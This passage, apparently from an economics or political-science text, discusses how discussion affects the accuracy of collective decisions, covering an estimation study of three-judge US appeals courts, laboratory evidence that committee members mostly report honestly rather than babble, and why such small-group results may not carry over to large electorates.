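Outside the laboratory, researchers don't assign the signals, and often nobody can check whether a decision was correct. Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2018), in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, nevertheless estimated how talking affects the accuracy of decisions in US courts of appeals, where three judges decide by majority whether a trial court made a legal error that affected its decision.

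Iaryczower and colleagues used data on 3,239 criminal cases between 1925 and 1996, which a 2016 version of their paper describes in detail. They could see how each judge voted, but not what the judges said to each other or which decisions were correct. So for each combination of judges' precision and biases, they asked whether some form of talk, followed by rational voting, could have produced the observed pattern of votes. For each of the many combinations where it could, they calculated how often the court would be wrong and compared this with how often the same judges would be wrong if they voted without talking.

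They found that talk tended to reduce errors when the judges' biases differed widely or their private information was poor, and to increase errors when the judges were like-minded and well informed. In some of the like-minded courts, every talk equilibrium that fit the data was less accurate than every no-talk equilibrium in which votes responded to the evidence.

It seems odd that discussion would help judges more when their biases differ, because people with the same goals should find it easiest to share evidence. Iaryczower and colleagues explain this through the bad equilibria. When judges expect their colleagues to be well informed, what they infer from the discussion can persuade all three to vote against their own evidence. Judges with very different biases need more convincing, so they can't sustain such an equilibrium. If they vote together as often as they do in the data, their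 discussion must have been informative.

The conclusion depends partly on how often trial courts are assumed to make errors. If half of the appealed decisions were wrong, a court that upheld more than three-quarters of them would have to make many mistakes however able its judges were, and the court's estimated error rate stays above 20%. If only one in five were wrong, capable judges could be right almost all the time. Talk then looks better, and for courts with large differences in bias it beats voting without talk. The comparison also assumes that judges who couldn't talk would have avoided the equilibria in which they ignore their evidence, but it allows bad equilibria with talk if they fit the votes, which makes it somewhat unfavorable to talk.

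These estimates also can't show that talk does harm when judges make the best use of it, because judges can always ignore what they hear. If talk made real courts worse, the judges must have been playing something other than the best equilibrium.

### Is babbling a good prediction?

None of these laboratory groups babbled, not even the two sets that were predicted to. Speakers mostly told the truth even when they would have gained by lying, and listeners mostly took messages at face value. A theorist predicting what a small committee will do should therefore start by assuming honest reports, and not give the babbling equilibrium equal weight just because it exists. Farrell and Rabin's view that people begin with the ordinary meaning of words fits the evidence well.

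But honest reports don't guarantee the efficient outcome. In several of these experiments, subjects counted the reports and followed the majority, which is efficient only if all the signals deserve the same weight. In the committee of three, the members would do no better by counting honest reports than by voting sincerely without talking.

The jar game can't reveal whether people would weigh reports by their precision, because its signals are usually equally precise. Puca and colleagues included an expert, but under majority rule, weighing the expert's evidence correctly gained only 1.9 points out of 100, and the expert usually had little more to offer than anyone else. An experiment on talk with a strong, known expert would better test how talk compares with delegation. In the delegation experiments, people trusted experts too much when handing over their votes, but they might give an expert's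 words either too much weight or too little.

Talk therefore seems most likely to fail because of how people use what they hear. Guarnaschelli and colleagues' subjects gave honest reports too little weight, while Burdea and Woon's gave shared opinions too much. These mistakes are not babbling, and they would persist even if everyone became more truthful.

### From small groups to elections

The largest groups in these experiments had nine members, and it isn't obvious that their behavior would carry over to an electorate.

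A vote in a small group has a real chance of deciding the outcome. Among five sincere voters with precision 0.7, the other four split evenly 26% of the time. If 10,000 other people each vote for one side with probability 52%, the chance of a tie among them is less than three in a million. Voters in an electorate that large have almost no material reason to listen carefully or judge what a report is worth. They may still be honest with their friends out of habit, as most of the Bonn students were, but we can't tell from the laboratory whether they would make the effort to become informed.

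A student who lied in the Bonn experiment could influence two listeners and gain a few cents, whereas a candidate or broadcaster can reach millions and may gain far more. About 18% of students lied for these small sums, which suggests that plenty of people would lie for larger ones.

Experimenters also settle several things that voters have to find out for themselves. They decide what each subject earns from each outcome (induced payoffs), which ensures that a correct answer exists and that subjects care about it. They also tell subjects what range of goals others may have and how reliable a signal is. In an election, people disagree about whether there is a correct answer and suspect each other of being partisans. Burdea and Woon's experiment relaxed only one of these conditions, by using beliefs that people already held, and the benefit of talking became much less uniform.

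In the laboratory, everyone in the group hears the whole conversation, whereas members of a large electorate hear different parts of a discussion from different people. Meirowitz's and Odora's results suggest that honesty is harder to sustain in large groups. Subjects in groups of three were more honest than equilibrium theory implied, so an electorate might be too, but experiments this small can't test a result that depends on having thousands of voters.
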